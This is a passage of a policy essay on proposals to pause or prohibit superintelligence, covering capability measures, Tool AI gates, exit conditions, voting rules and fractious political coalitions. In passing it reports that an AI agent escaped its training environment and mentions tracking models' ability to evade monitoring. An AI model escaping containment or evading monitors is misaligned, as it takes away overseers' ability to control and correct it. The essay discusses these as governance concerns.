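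3. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment.

Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Another difficulty is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with −ln p adding up to 70 for each. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other splits it into 140, the losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50, and the second model looks much more advanced. These numbers are invented, but Davidmanheim reports that Anthropic does use many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit would bind Anthropic sooner. OpenAI employees replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the difference was easy to correct.

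*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could cheat a perplexity limit: it could train a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they would have to read the training methods and data to catch subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because people could improve a flawed standard over time.

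These people were arguing about facts, such as which measure best predicts danger, and about procedure, such as who should audit the companies. None of them appealed to human nature. They all worry about losing control of AI and still couldn't agree on what to measure, so shared fear isn't enough to produce a law. But to make progress, they need competent auditors much more than a common philosophy.

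The choice of measure does involve values once the rest of the coalition joins in. Kaplan wants above all to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and his additional measures suit that aim. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise wants people to track AI's share of the work of building new models. A trade union might prefer to measure the share of paid jobs a system can do, and an opponent of oligarchy might measure how much computing power one company owns. To choose among these measures, legislators have to decide which danger the law should mainly prevent.

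### Which tools would stay legal?

Anthony Aguirre of FLI had proposed a different boundary seven months before the Statement. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) locates the danger in the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that plays Go better than anyone is highly intelligent but not general, while a chatbot that can discuss anything but waits for instructions is general but not autonomous. Aguirre wants governments to bar systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable humans. Developers could still build what he calls Tool AI, which he expects to transform medicine, science and education.

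Aguirre's gates would close before the Statement's prohibition applied, because the prohibition covers only systems that significantly outperform everyone. To keep the gates closed, he would have governments cap the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI, partly through security features in the chips. He thinks enforcement is feasible because few companies make these chips. Anyone who built a system with all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for any harm it caused even if they had not been careless. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection from that liability.

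Whether a tool would remain a tool is a factual question that recent events have made more pressing. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that autonomy lagged behind the other two properties. In September 2026, according to Constantin, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it. Programmers can also make a chatbot more autonomous by letting it run commands and feeding the results back to it. Inspectors would therefore have to check how people use general models as well as how developers train them.

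The exemption for tools also divides people who fear different things. Imagine a bookkeeping firm with 50 employees that buys a brilliant general tool with no autonomy. Two people stay to approve its work, and the other 48 lose their jobs. The gates are still closed, because a human approves every decision. Someone who fears extinction may be content with this, but a trade unionist may want a narrower exemption. They could bargain over it, as governments and unions do over other machines. But people who agree with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute that work is essential to human dignity would not think severance pay replaced everything the 48 had lost.

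### Does it matter if people merge with machines?

The pause's boundary involves human nature most directly when it is set by comparison with people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman want to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", and to loosen the limits as human abilities grow. People might become more capable through better schools, better software or brain implants. If implants count, every improvement to human beings would permit a stronger machine. The threshold in the Statement's definition also rises as people become more capable, because an AI has to outperform "all humans", including any who have enhanced themselves.

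An enhanced person is a harder case. Suppose a woman connects her brain to an AI and together they outperform everyone else at nearly all cognitive tasks. Two regulators could agree on every measurement of her abilities, yet one could see a person using a tool and leave her alone, while the other could see a superintelligence with a human component and try to disconnect her, perhaps against her will.

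Drafters could avoid most of this dispute by applying the same limits to an AI whether it runs in a data centre or in a device connected to someone's brain. Only combinations of brain and AI that could do much more than the AI alone would then need a special rule. Transhumanists and religious conservatives would fight over that rule, but nobody has yet built such a combination, so a treaty could leave the rule to a later conference.

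### Safely and controllably

The coalition's two documents differ by one word in the condition for ending the ban. The Statement requires consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably", as Hardin quotes it. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, published by the Future of Life Institute, requires consensus only that it "can be done" that way. One careful laboratory might show that superintelligence can be safe, but showing that it will be safe requires predicting how every company and government able to build it would act, including reckless and hostile ones. Computer scientists have no special knowledge of that, and no laboratory experiment could establish it.

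Even the easier condition is far from being met. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in a comment under Davidmanheim's post that even if it became safe to resume development, nobody knows how to get strong evidence of this, and nobody is likely to find out soon.

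Supporters of a pause will also disagree about how much risk is acceptable and whose safety counts. No safety test can determine the acceptable risk, which depends partly on what people hope to gain, as the model of thresholds showed. A system could be safe for the country that runs it and dangerous for that country's enemies. It could also protect everyone alive while leaving their grandchildren no real choices. One of the Declaration's principles addresses this last possibility by opposing AI that would "irreversibly limit our agency over our future".

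"Controllably" raises the question of who has control. Under the Declaration, "Humanity must remain in control", but in practice some person or committee would operate the off-switch. Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that whoever could steer a superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the world. Altman also worries about this, and said in August 2026 that people should "deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). If OpenAI proved that its own executives could direct a superintelligence perfectly, signatories who fear concentrated power could accept the test results and still object, on grounds of values and procedure, to those executives being in charge.

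There is also a factual dispute about whether anyone could control such a system. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman conceding that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Aguirre calls superhuman general AI "inherently uncontrollable". If he is right, the condition for ending the pause can never be met, and the pause is in effect a permanent ban.

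Yet Aguirre does not want to rule out superintelligence permanently. He writes that people may eventually choose to build "more sovereign" systems, which he hopes would resemble "wise and powerful benefactors". A sovereign benefactor would not be under human control, so building one seems to violate the Declaration his own institute organised. He might answer that humanity would still have made the choice. A signatory who thinks human beings ought to govern themselves could reply that no generation may give up self-government for the next. They would then be arguing about what self-government is for, and perhaps about human nature.

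### Which scientists, and which public?

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines a scientific consensus as general agreement among experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. Bommasani argues that AI policy has no proper way of forming one, because Bengio's International Scientific Report on AI, written by 96 experts, mainly brings existing evidence together, and the governments' AI summits are too political. Bommasani therefore proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, lead the effort to form a consensus.

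The proposal concerns AI policy in general, but its two tests would suit the coalition's exit condition. A process is legitimate if the participants are real experts and other scientists can easily join. A consensus is credible if it comes from a legitimate process, rests on evidence and is free of outside pressure. NeurIPS does well on the first test but less well on the second, because many of its attendees and organisers work in industry and it depends heavily on industry money. Bommasani thinks the organisers could manage this much as they already manage conflicts of interest in peer review. That may be too hopeful when the question is whether the reviewers' employers may build an extremely valuable product. But a panel that excluded everyone from industry would lose many of the people who understand the systems best.

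Bommasani's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Governments and organisations nominate its experts, who reach conclusions through repeated discussion rather than by voting. When they cannot agree, they describe the competing interpretations, record dissent and use standard terms for uncertainty, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%.

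That would be an honest way to report on superintelligence, but it would not by itself end a pause, because scientists can agree on the probability of keeping control while somebody else has to decide whether it is high enough. If the panel concluded that humans would very likely keep control, the chance of losing it could still be 10%, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable if the result could be extinction. Even "virtually certain", the IPCC's term for at least 99%, would leave a chance of up to 1%.

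The public in "strong public buy-in" could be the citizens of the country that builds the machine or everyone it might kill. OpenAI took the second view in its 2023 *Governance of superintelligence*. The company wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds of AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Aguirre also wants the decision made "deliberately by humanity as a whole".

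The two main ways of counting humanity's votes would give very different results. If each person had a vote, China and India would have about a third of the votes and the United States about 4%. If each state had a vote, a few dozen small countries could outvote all three. If only citizens of the countries building superintelligence voted, most of the people at risk would have no say. This is mainly a dispute about procedure and fairness, and federations and international bodies have settled similar disputes by compromise. But they have not had to decide whether a majority may expose a minority to a risk of extinction, and someone who thinks rights are absolute may say no majority is large enough to justify this.

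### Who pays for the delay?

A pause would hurt companies first, and it would hurt careful ones more if the rules did not bind their rivals. Altman and Brockman said OpenAI's own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin, and they want shared rules for that reason. Larsen and colleagues warn of a later danger. If researchers keep discovering better training methods during a pause but may not use them, a company that broke the rules, or a thief who stole the methods, could use the accumulated discoveries to advance very quickly. Banning research as well would reduce this danger but require much more intrusive inspections.

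Some patients might die because of a pause. OpenAI argues that AI is already helping people find treatments, and Bourgon thinks a superintelligence that people could steer would bring a degree of abundance and flourishing impossible without one. Whether Aguirre's tools could provide most of the same medical benefits is a factual question. If they could not, a mother whose disease has no cure might reasonably ask why she should die to protect people from a risk she considers small. That dispute is about values, but it doesn't require a theory of human nature, because a Christian and an atheist can both want her to live.

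Some people would see a drug that let everyone live to 200 as a cure for old age, while others would call it an alteration of human life. A pause on superintelligence would not settle whether to allow the drug, since researchers might develop it using a medical tool that the pause permits. Drafters can therefore leave that question to medical law. However, people who see ageing as a disease will blame the pause for many more deaths than people who don't.

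### If control were proved

In one hypothetical case, independent laboratories demonstrate in 2045 a method of controlling superintelligence that works on every system they test. Scientists from rival countries confirm the results, and a panel like Bommasani's reports a consensus that covers how governments and companies will behave. The danger that Stuart Russell gave as his reason for signing is then almost gone.

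If superintelligence were proven controllable, those who feared only extinction or loss of control would leave the coalition first. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build superintelligence someday, and Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that it would be great to have one that people could steer to good ends. They might well campaign to lift the ban. Joe Allen, Michael Toscano and the trade unionists would stay, because that proof would not address any of their objections. Aguirre would probably also stay, since he writes that many of the risks remain even if AI reliably does what people want.

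The two documents would then require different things. Under the Statement, the prohibition is "not lifted before" both conditions hold. If the scientific condition is met, the ban stays in force until there is strong public buy-in, and even then the Statement does not oblige a government to lift it. Under the Declaration, development "should be prohibited until" the conditions hold, which suggests that the ban then lapses. Toscano could reply that he had agreed only with the spirit of the Declaration, and that its principles on family and human control still applied.

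The decision would then depend on the public. Of the 64% who opposed superhuman AI in Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, just over half did so only until somebody proved it safe. If all of those people changed sides, the opposition would fall to 30%. A government that required a simple majority would probably lift the ban, while one that required three quarters could not. Opinions will have changed by 2045, but the choice of threshold could still decide the result.

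Yudkowsky and Soares would have no reason to regret the coalition's breakup, since the coalition would have kept everyone alive until somebody solved the problem. For Toscano and Allen, the pause would have postponed the disaster and helped to prepare for it.

### Agreeing on who decides

Supporters of a pause can reply that people can agree on who decides without agreeing on the answer, as they do with a constitution. A treaty could name a scientific panel, a voting method and the majority needed to end the pause.

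Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal for what a superintelligence should do, takes this idea much further. On the If Anyone Builds It site, they describe an AI that would look for wishes people would share if they knew more. Toscano and a transhumanist, for example, might both want a world in which families who reject enhancement can live undisturbed beside people who embrace it. Where people still disagreed about fundamental moral questions, the AI would fall back on principles they shared for handling such disagreements. It would only have to solve enough problems to avoid a catastrophe.

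Yudkowsky and Soares think that consulting all living humans, and nobody else, is the obvious default that people who disagree could settle on, though they don't claim it is ideal. Animals and future generations would count only through the living people who care about them, or who would if they knew more.

This cannot be how the pause ends, because it needs a superintelligence that somebody can already aim precisely. It also rests on a contestable view of people's wishes. Someone who thinks human desires are corrupt might distrust a machine that tried to perfect them. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a person who wishes to do God's will would still wish it after learning more, so the AI would take that wish into account. But many of their allies would refuse to let a machine interpret their wishes, however accurately it did so. Yudkowsky and Soares expect endless arguments over the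 principles and details.

An ordinary vote is more practical, but someone has to decide who may take part. Most elections exclude children, who would live with the result longest. By the time of the vote, some people may also think that certain AI systems deserve a say. The Declaration's rule against legal personhood for AI would exclude those systems, so a voting rule based on it would settle one dispute about human nature before the vote. This is a real objection, although it affects who may vote more than how human voters would choose.

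A more serious problem is that the losers might never get another chance. People accept defeat in an election partly because they can win the next one. A country that votes to continue the pause can vote again in five years, but it may be unable to reverse a decision to build a superintelligence. That is a good reason to require more support for ending a pause than for extending it, such as two-thirds majorities in two votes several years apart. Patients who would die between the votes could object that their loss is also irreversible. A series of small steps, like the successive limits OpenAI proposes, would give people more chances to stop, provided they noticed in time that a step had gone wrong.

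Procedures therefore contain some of the value judgements that their supporters hope to avoid. They are still worth having, because people need to agree on far less to set a voting rule than to decide whether humanity should share the world with superior minds. A voting rule would be easiest to agree on early, before polls show which side a two-thirds rule would favour.

### What governments have agreed so far

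Governments have begun to agree on rules for advanced AI by leaving out the hardest decisions. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

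The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how companies manage those risks; and the public should have confidence that AI is a force for good.

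| | Is it binding? | Does it limit capability? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No, though binding rules are possible | No | The companies, their boards and auditors |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet negotiated | Not among the four guardrails | Independent experts |
| OpenAI's proposal | No, companies would make commitments | Yes, at a level still to be chosen | Nobody named |
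| Statement on Superintelligence | It asks for a prohibition | Yes, until its conditions hold | Nobody named |

Burnham's guardrails on stepping in and on public confidence resemble the Statement's conditions of controllability and public buy-in. But the Statement would ban the development of superintelligence until its conditions are met, whereas Burnham's announcement would commit governments to the goals without a ban. That makes the compact easier for governments to accept, because a country that hopes to build superintelligence can endorse human control as readily as one that hopes nobody will.

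Burnham's first guardrail begins "AI does what we want", and the governments that negotiate it may have very different ideas of who "we" are. Burnham said elected governments should shape AI's future, which some G20 members are unlikely to accept as a general rule. The governments could still agree on incident reports and inspections. Before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion. If those standards specify who may switch off a dangerous system, and on whose orders, governments will have to negotiate what human control means in practice.

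## Can a coalition held together by fear last?

Governments will negotiate over human control only as long as voters and legislators keep asking for it. A signature records what someone wanted on one day, not whether they will keep working with political opponents through elections, fundraising and attacks from their own party. The best test so far is Humans First, a campaign group that tried to put the American left and right into one organisation and gave up after about a month.

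### One organisation with two wings

In March 2026 more than fifty people attended a Humans First town hall at a church on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Spitfire News, an independent newsletter whose reporter was openly wary of the alliance, describes a mostly liberal audience and three speakers with backgrounds in left-wing organising. Joe Allen, who had voted for Trump, sat in a back corner and did not speak. Humans First wanted politicians to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies. Alexander McCoy, who ran the group's left wing, said the campaign had given him "weird bedfellows" and that he disagreed with some of them about practically everything else.

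The right wing was run by Amy Kremer, a veteran of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009. She helped organise the Washington rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. In April the group relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" with Kremer in charge. The left wing began forming its own organisation, and McCoy departed along the way. Allen, whom the group had for a time called a senior fellow, left because he had wanted a movement that belonged to neither side.

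Kremer told the conservative Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that "in reality, it just wasn't going to work", because the left and the right organise differently and use different words. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* adds another reason. Accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible, had been calling Humans First a front for the left. Trump listens to several of these critics, and he tends to distrust groups that are friendly with Democrats.

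Neither explanation has anything to do with human nature, or much to do with AI. Two people who agreed entirely about the image of God could still have fallen out over Kamala Harris. So a shared account of human nature would probably not have saved the organisation, although one group that lasted a month in this form is weak evidence.

The split may also matter less than it seems. An organisation needs common leaders, donors and mailing lists, whereas a coalition can consist of separate groups that back the same bill. Sanders and Bannon still shared a stage in September, five months after Humans First divided.

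But separate groups write separate policies. In May, more than 60 Trump allies signed a Humans First letter asking the White House to review the most powerful AI models before their release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. Gold (2026) reported in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* that the group published an "America First AI Policy" in October that included both measures. A review before release is not a pause, and McCoy's supporters seem unlikely to campaign for visa restrictions.

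### Is Humans First a front?

The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* makes the harshest version of the charge, calling Humans First a "censorship vehicle" that effective altruists built to win over conservatives. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good, and its donors have spent heavily on AI safety. The Dossier is a partisan source, and its publisher, Jordan Schachtel, also advises the advocacy group Innovation Council Action on policy. The article treats AI safety rules as a plan to control speech but cites no Humans First proposal that would do this.

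But its account of the group's origins is largely right. According to Transformer, Allen began discussing the idea in the summer of 2025 with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Zhang and a colleague incorporated the group in January 2026, and CAIS lent it money to start. CAIS asked Brendan Steinhauser and others who might lead the conservative half, and he recommended Kremer. Between November 2022 and early 2024, CAIS had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has roots in effective altruism and is backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder, so it has an interest here too.

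Kremer replied that she had not heard of effective altruism until a couple of months earlier. She told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had given CAIS nothing for several years and that Humans First was already independent when she joined. That may be true, but the group has not repaid the loan, and Kremer will not say how large it is, which a conservative donor might reasonably want to know.

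The supporters may still be sincere. Even The Dossier allows that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck may be, and complains that the organisers "harvested" opinions the two men already held. If so, the organisers did not create this fear among conservatives.

The supporters' aims are less clear. In July, Humans First held a national day of protest against data centres. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people stood in wildfire smoke and then heavy rain to oppose a data centre that CoreWeave was planning. They included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties, and those who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First except its name. Renee Spaziani, a local organiser, learned only that day about Kremer's part in the January 6 rally. "My focus is on opposing the data center," she said. The protest showed real opposition to the data centre, but it is poor evidence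 that anyone there wanted a pause on superintelligence.

Critics still attacked Humans First after it became purely conservative. The same month, Schmad (2026) charged in *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion*, a report for the right-leaning Fox News, that the group had enlisted Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists for its protests. Opponents can attack any cross-party campaign this way, because they can always find someone in it from the other side.

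People on the left suspect instead that talk of extinction helps the biggest AI companies get the policies they want. Spitfire News recalls a 2024 Politico report in which critics called CAIS and similar groups a "smokescreen" for those companies, an accusation the groups disputed. The newsletter's reporter, who heard organisers at the town hall warn that AI could kill everyone, would not go so far as to say that the industry was hoodwinking them all.

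The suspicion is reasonable about some policies. If superintelligence is extremely dangerous, a government might conclude that only a few trusted companies should be allowed to build it, which would benefit those companies. A prohibition would stop them from building what they have promised their investors. Left-wing critics therefore have more reason to worry about how politicians use the fear than about the prohibition the coalition demands.

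### One demand or many?

The Kenilworth protest also illustrates a choice campaigners face. They can ask only for a pause, as Yudkowsky and Soares advise, or add demands about children, jobs, privacy and data centres, as the Pro-Human AI Declaration largely does.

Adding demands to a coalition's programme helps it fill meetings but makes it harder to pass laws. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a programme has five demands, 80% of people accept each one, and people's views on each are independent. Only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, accept all five. But if one person in ten cares enough about any given demand to go to a meeting, then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, care enough about at least one of the five, compared with 10% for a single demand. Real opinions cluster, so both effects would be weaker in practice.

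The coalition struggles to find people who care enough about its single demand. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that campaigners begin with the danger that moves people least, when concrete, nearby harms are what make them act.

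Data centres do prompt people to act. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) cites a Fox News poll in which 70% of voters opposed building an AI data centre in their community. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new ones, and Amy Acton, the Democrat running for governor of Ohio, called for a "conditional moratorium". But if CoreWeave moved its plans from Kenilworth to another town, Kenilworth's residents would have won without reducing the world's computing power. Campaigners who rely on local opposition may lose it once residents get what they want.

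Humans in Control, a new cross-party group, hopes to lead people from concern about child safety, job losses and surveillance to concern about the loss of human control by explaining how they connect. In *Announcing Humans in Control*, the group admits that this may not work, because people may care about present harms without wanting to organise against larger ones. It may also fail to win trust across party lines, the group says, which is what Kremer said had defeated Humans First.

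The demands in a wide programme can also conflict. At the New York town hall, nearly everyone raised a hand when asked whether they worried about mass surveillance. Yet Humans First supported Florida's proposed AI Bill of Rights, which would have required a parent's consent for children to have accounts with companion chatbots. Companies would probably have to check ages to enforce that rule, perhaps by collecting identity documents from adults as well. Spitfire News argues that such laws would require the surveillance that the audience feared. Allen dismissed the objection. The Declaration's supporters want to protect both children and privacy, so they can expect this argument in every state that writes such a bill.

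Some on the left also ask who would enforce these laws. The newsletter points out that a federal bill needing Democratic votes to pass would probably take effect under Trump, and that a governor like Ron DeSantis might enforce a state law. This is also a fair question about a pause, because its inspectors would answer to the same officials.

A single demand avoids the dispute over chatbots and identity documents, but not disputes about policy. Under the heading "Different policies, same fears", a conservative columnist writes in The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI* that an article by Sanders on AI's dangers sounded like something the columnist could have written. Sanders and the columnist could still both support a prohibition if the bill contained little else.

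### Does the movement need a story?

Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, a Californian advocacy group, thinks that policies alone will not move enough people. In *The Critics are Right*, a Substack essay addressed to fellow progressives, she complains that their work on AI "lacks soul". They talk about algorithmic bias and surveillance capitalism, she says, while ordinary people worry that a machine is taking their children's attention or passing itself off as a loving partner. She argues that to limit corporate power and protect workers, the left must attach its programme to "a story about what it means to be human" and describe a future worth wanting. She says the most compelling argument for regulation she has heard came from Bannon.

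Bracy attended the New Orleans meeting that produced the Declaration. She had never met 97% of the people there, yet she found them "remarkably aligned", and she left thinking about the soul and how it related to her work. She believes the Declaration could become the basis of a new politics that overturns the usual division between left and right, but says it lacks the narrative coherence a political statement needs.

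One objection is that a coherent story would break the coalition. Allen has one, in which Silicon Valley's transhumanists want human invention to supersede God's creation. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) has another, in which billionaires are the villains. Many of Ekō's supporters would not identify with Allen's story, and some of Allen's readers admire certain billionaires. The Declaration is incoherent partly because its drafters wanted both groups to sign.

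Bracy's argument still holds against the reply if each group tells its own story, which is all she asks for in much of her essay. Humans First can talk about faith and country while a progressive group talks about work and solidarity. But the stories also suggest different policies. If the villains are billionaires, a natural remedy is to break up or tax their companies, whereas a tax will do nothing if the danger is a godless attempt to remake mankind. The better each side's story works, the more its supporters may want from a law, and the less a bare prohibition will satisfy them.

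People can also be moved without any theory of human nature. Bracy was in tears when a mother in New Orleans described how her child had died after an encounter with a chatbot, and nobody in the room needed to share the mother's religion to understand her. No one can give similar testimony about superintelligence, so campaigners may have to draw on the feelings that other harms provoke.

### Would either party hold?

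The left may not join the coalition in large numbers. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that much of the intellectual left has written AI off as "spicy autocomplete", a program that guesses the next word and understands nothing. It finds versions of this view in The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1. Someone who believes this will see little point in prohibiting superintelligence, because they think the companies are selling an illusion and the market will expose them. The essay compares this dismissal of AI to conservatives' old habit of rejecting climate change because carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere.

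Politicians on the left take AI more seriously. Sanders is one exception the essay names, and Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told Transformer that his constituents worry about what AI can do rather than doubt that it works. Bracy mostly accepts the criticism but reports that TechEquity leads more than 40 left-leaning groups campaigning for AI rules in California. But taking AI seriously does not mean supporting a pause. Axios reported that by August 2026 the Democrats most likely to run for president in 2028 were avoiding reporters' questions about Sanders's proposal.

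Some AI safety advocates have doubts about conservatives. At the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025, the conservative psychologist Geoffrey Miller said that superintelligence would ruin people's chances of survival, as well as education, work, marriage and religion. He called for a global halt. Many other speakers attacked the technology industry, and people who work on AI safety then debated online whether to treat the audience as allies.

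The sceptics thought many of the complaints were about AI's politics. A company could satisfy someone who hates "woke" chatbots by building a right-wing one, which would be no safer. They also thought a large part of the movement might change its mind if Trump did, because it was loyal to him. And they doubted that nationalists would support international controls that included China. Others answered that allies do not have to be friends, and noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had fought Hitler together. Miller asked one sceptic how many Trump supporters he had talked to about AI.

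Trump tested the argument a year later, when he wrote on 14 September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and called AI risk a "HOAX" (Nicastro, 2026, *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, The American Conservative). Walker (2026), *Trump Claims the Only AI “Guardrail” Needed Is Himself*, reported on the left-leaning site Truthout that he had also called people who warn of AI's harms "traitors".

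Bannon spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington the next day anyway. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) from Raw Story, another left-leaning site. But Nicastro saw other congressional Republicans repeating the president's message, with beating China as their main argument and effective altruism as the enemy within. He doubted that the country was about to come together and deal soberly with the problem.

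The conservative half of the coalition did not vanish when its leader turned on it, which is a better result than sceptics had predicted. But telling a reporter that AI is risky is much easier than voting against a president of one's own party, and the lawmakers have not had to cast such a vote on a prohibition. Trump's position also moved when he signed a safety accord with six AI companies two weeks after calling the risk a hoax. Kremer's strategy depends on such changes. "I know the president can be moved on issues," she told Transformer. If she is right, people who follow him could return to the coalition as quickly as they left.

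One of the sceptics said he would rather have the Catholic Church as an ally because he trusted it to be coherent about human dignity. His remark gives some support to the policy objection. People who oppose superintelligence because of their beliefs about human beings have a reason that does not depend on any president, while those who are following their political side may stop when it does. An account of human nature might therefore help a movement last, even if nobody needs one to join. Members would not all need the same account, since a Catholic and a socialist can each remain committed for different reasons.

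### United against one company

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published a statement that brought together a far wider alliance than Humans First had. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories include Nate Soares, Joe Allen, Anthony Aguirre, Geoffrey Miller and leaders of the campaign group PauseAI, as well as the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon and one of his movement's best-known critics, Émile Torres.

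According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), Dan Hendrycks said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but recognise the danger of a company that mistakes its own dominance for the greater good. Dellinger (2026) gives a less flattering explanation in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*: the wording was vague enough for almost anyone to sign.

Someone who thinks there is too much AI regulation and someone who thinks there is too little can both agree with the statement's claim that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation". An advocate of open-source AI could take this to mean that the company wanted rules its smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Constantin reports that CAIS, by contrast, accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

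The alliance shows that people with opposite hopes for AI can act together quickly against a particular company, and that some of them share a fear of concentrated power. It also counts against the idea that CAIS is a front for Anthropic, effective altruists' favourite AI company. Moskovitz, whose money helped fund CAIS, had invested in Anthropic, but CAIS attacked the company just before the largest share offering in history.

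The text asks readers only to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power, which they could do by refusing to buy its shares or by using a competitor's model. It mentions no prohibition, treaty or law, so it is not evidence of support for a pause. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, but they can't all be counted as supporters of a prohibition, because some want AI built as fast as possible. Verdon can be content if Anthropic falls behind its competitors, while PauseAI's leaders want every company to stop competing to build AI.
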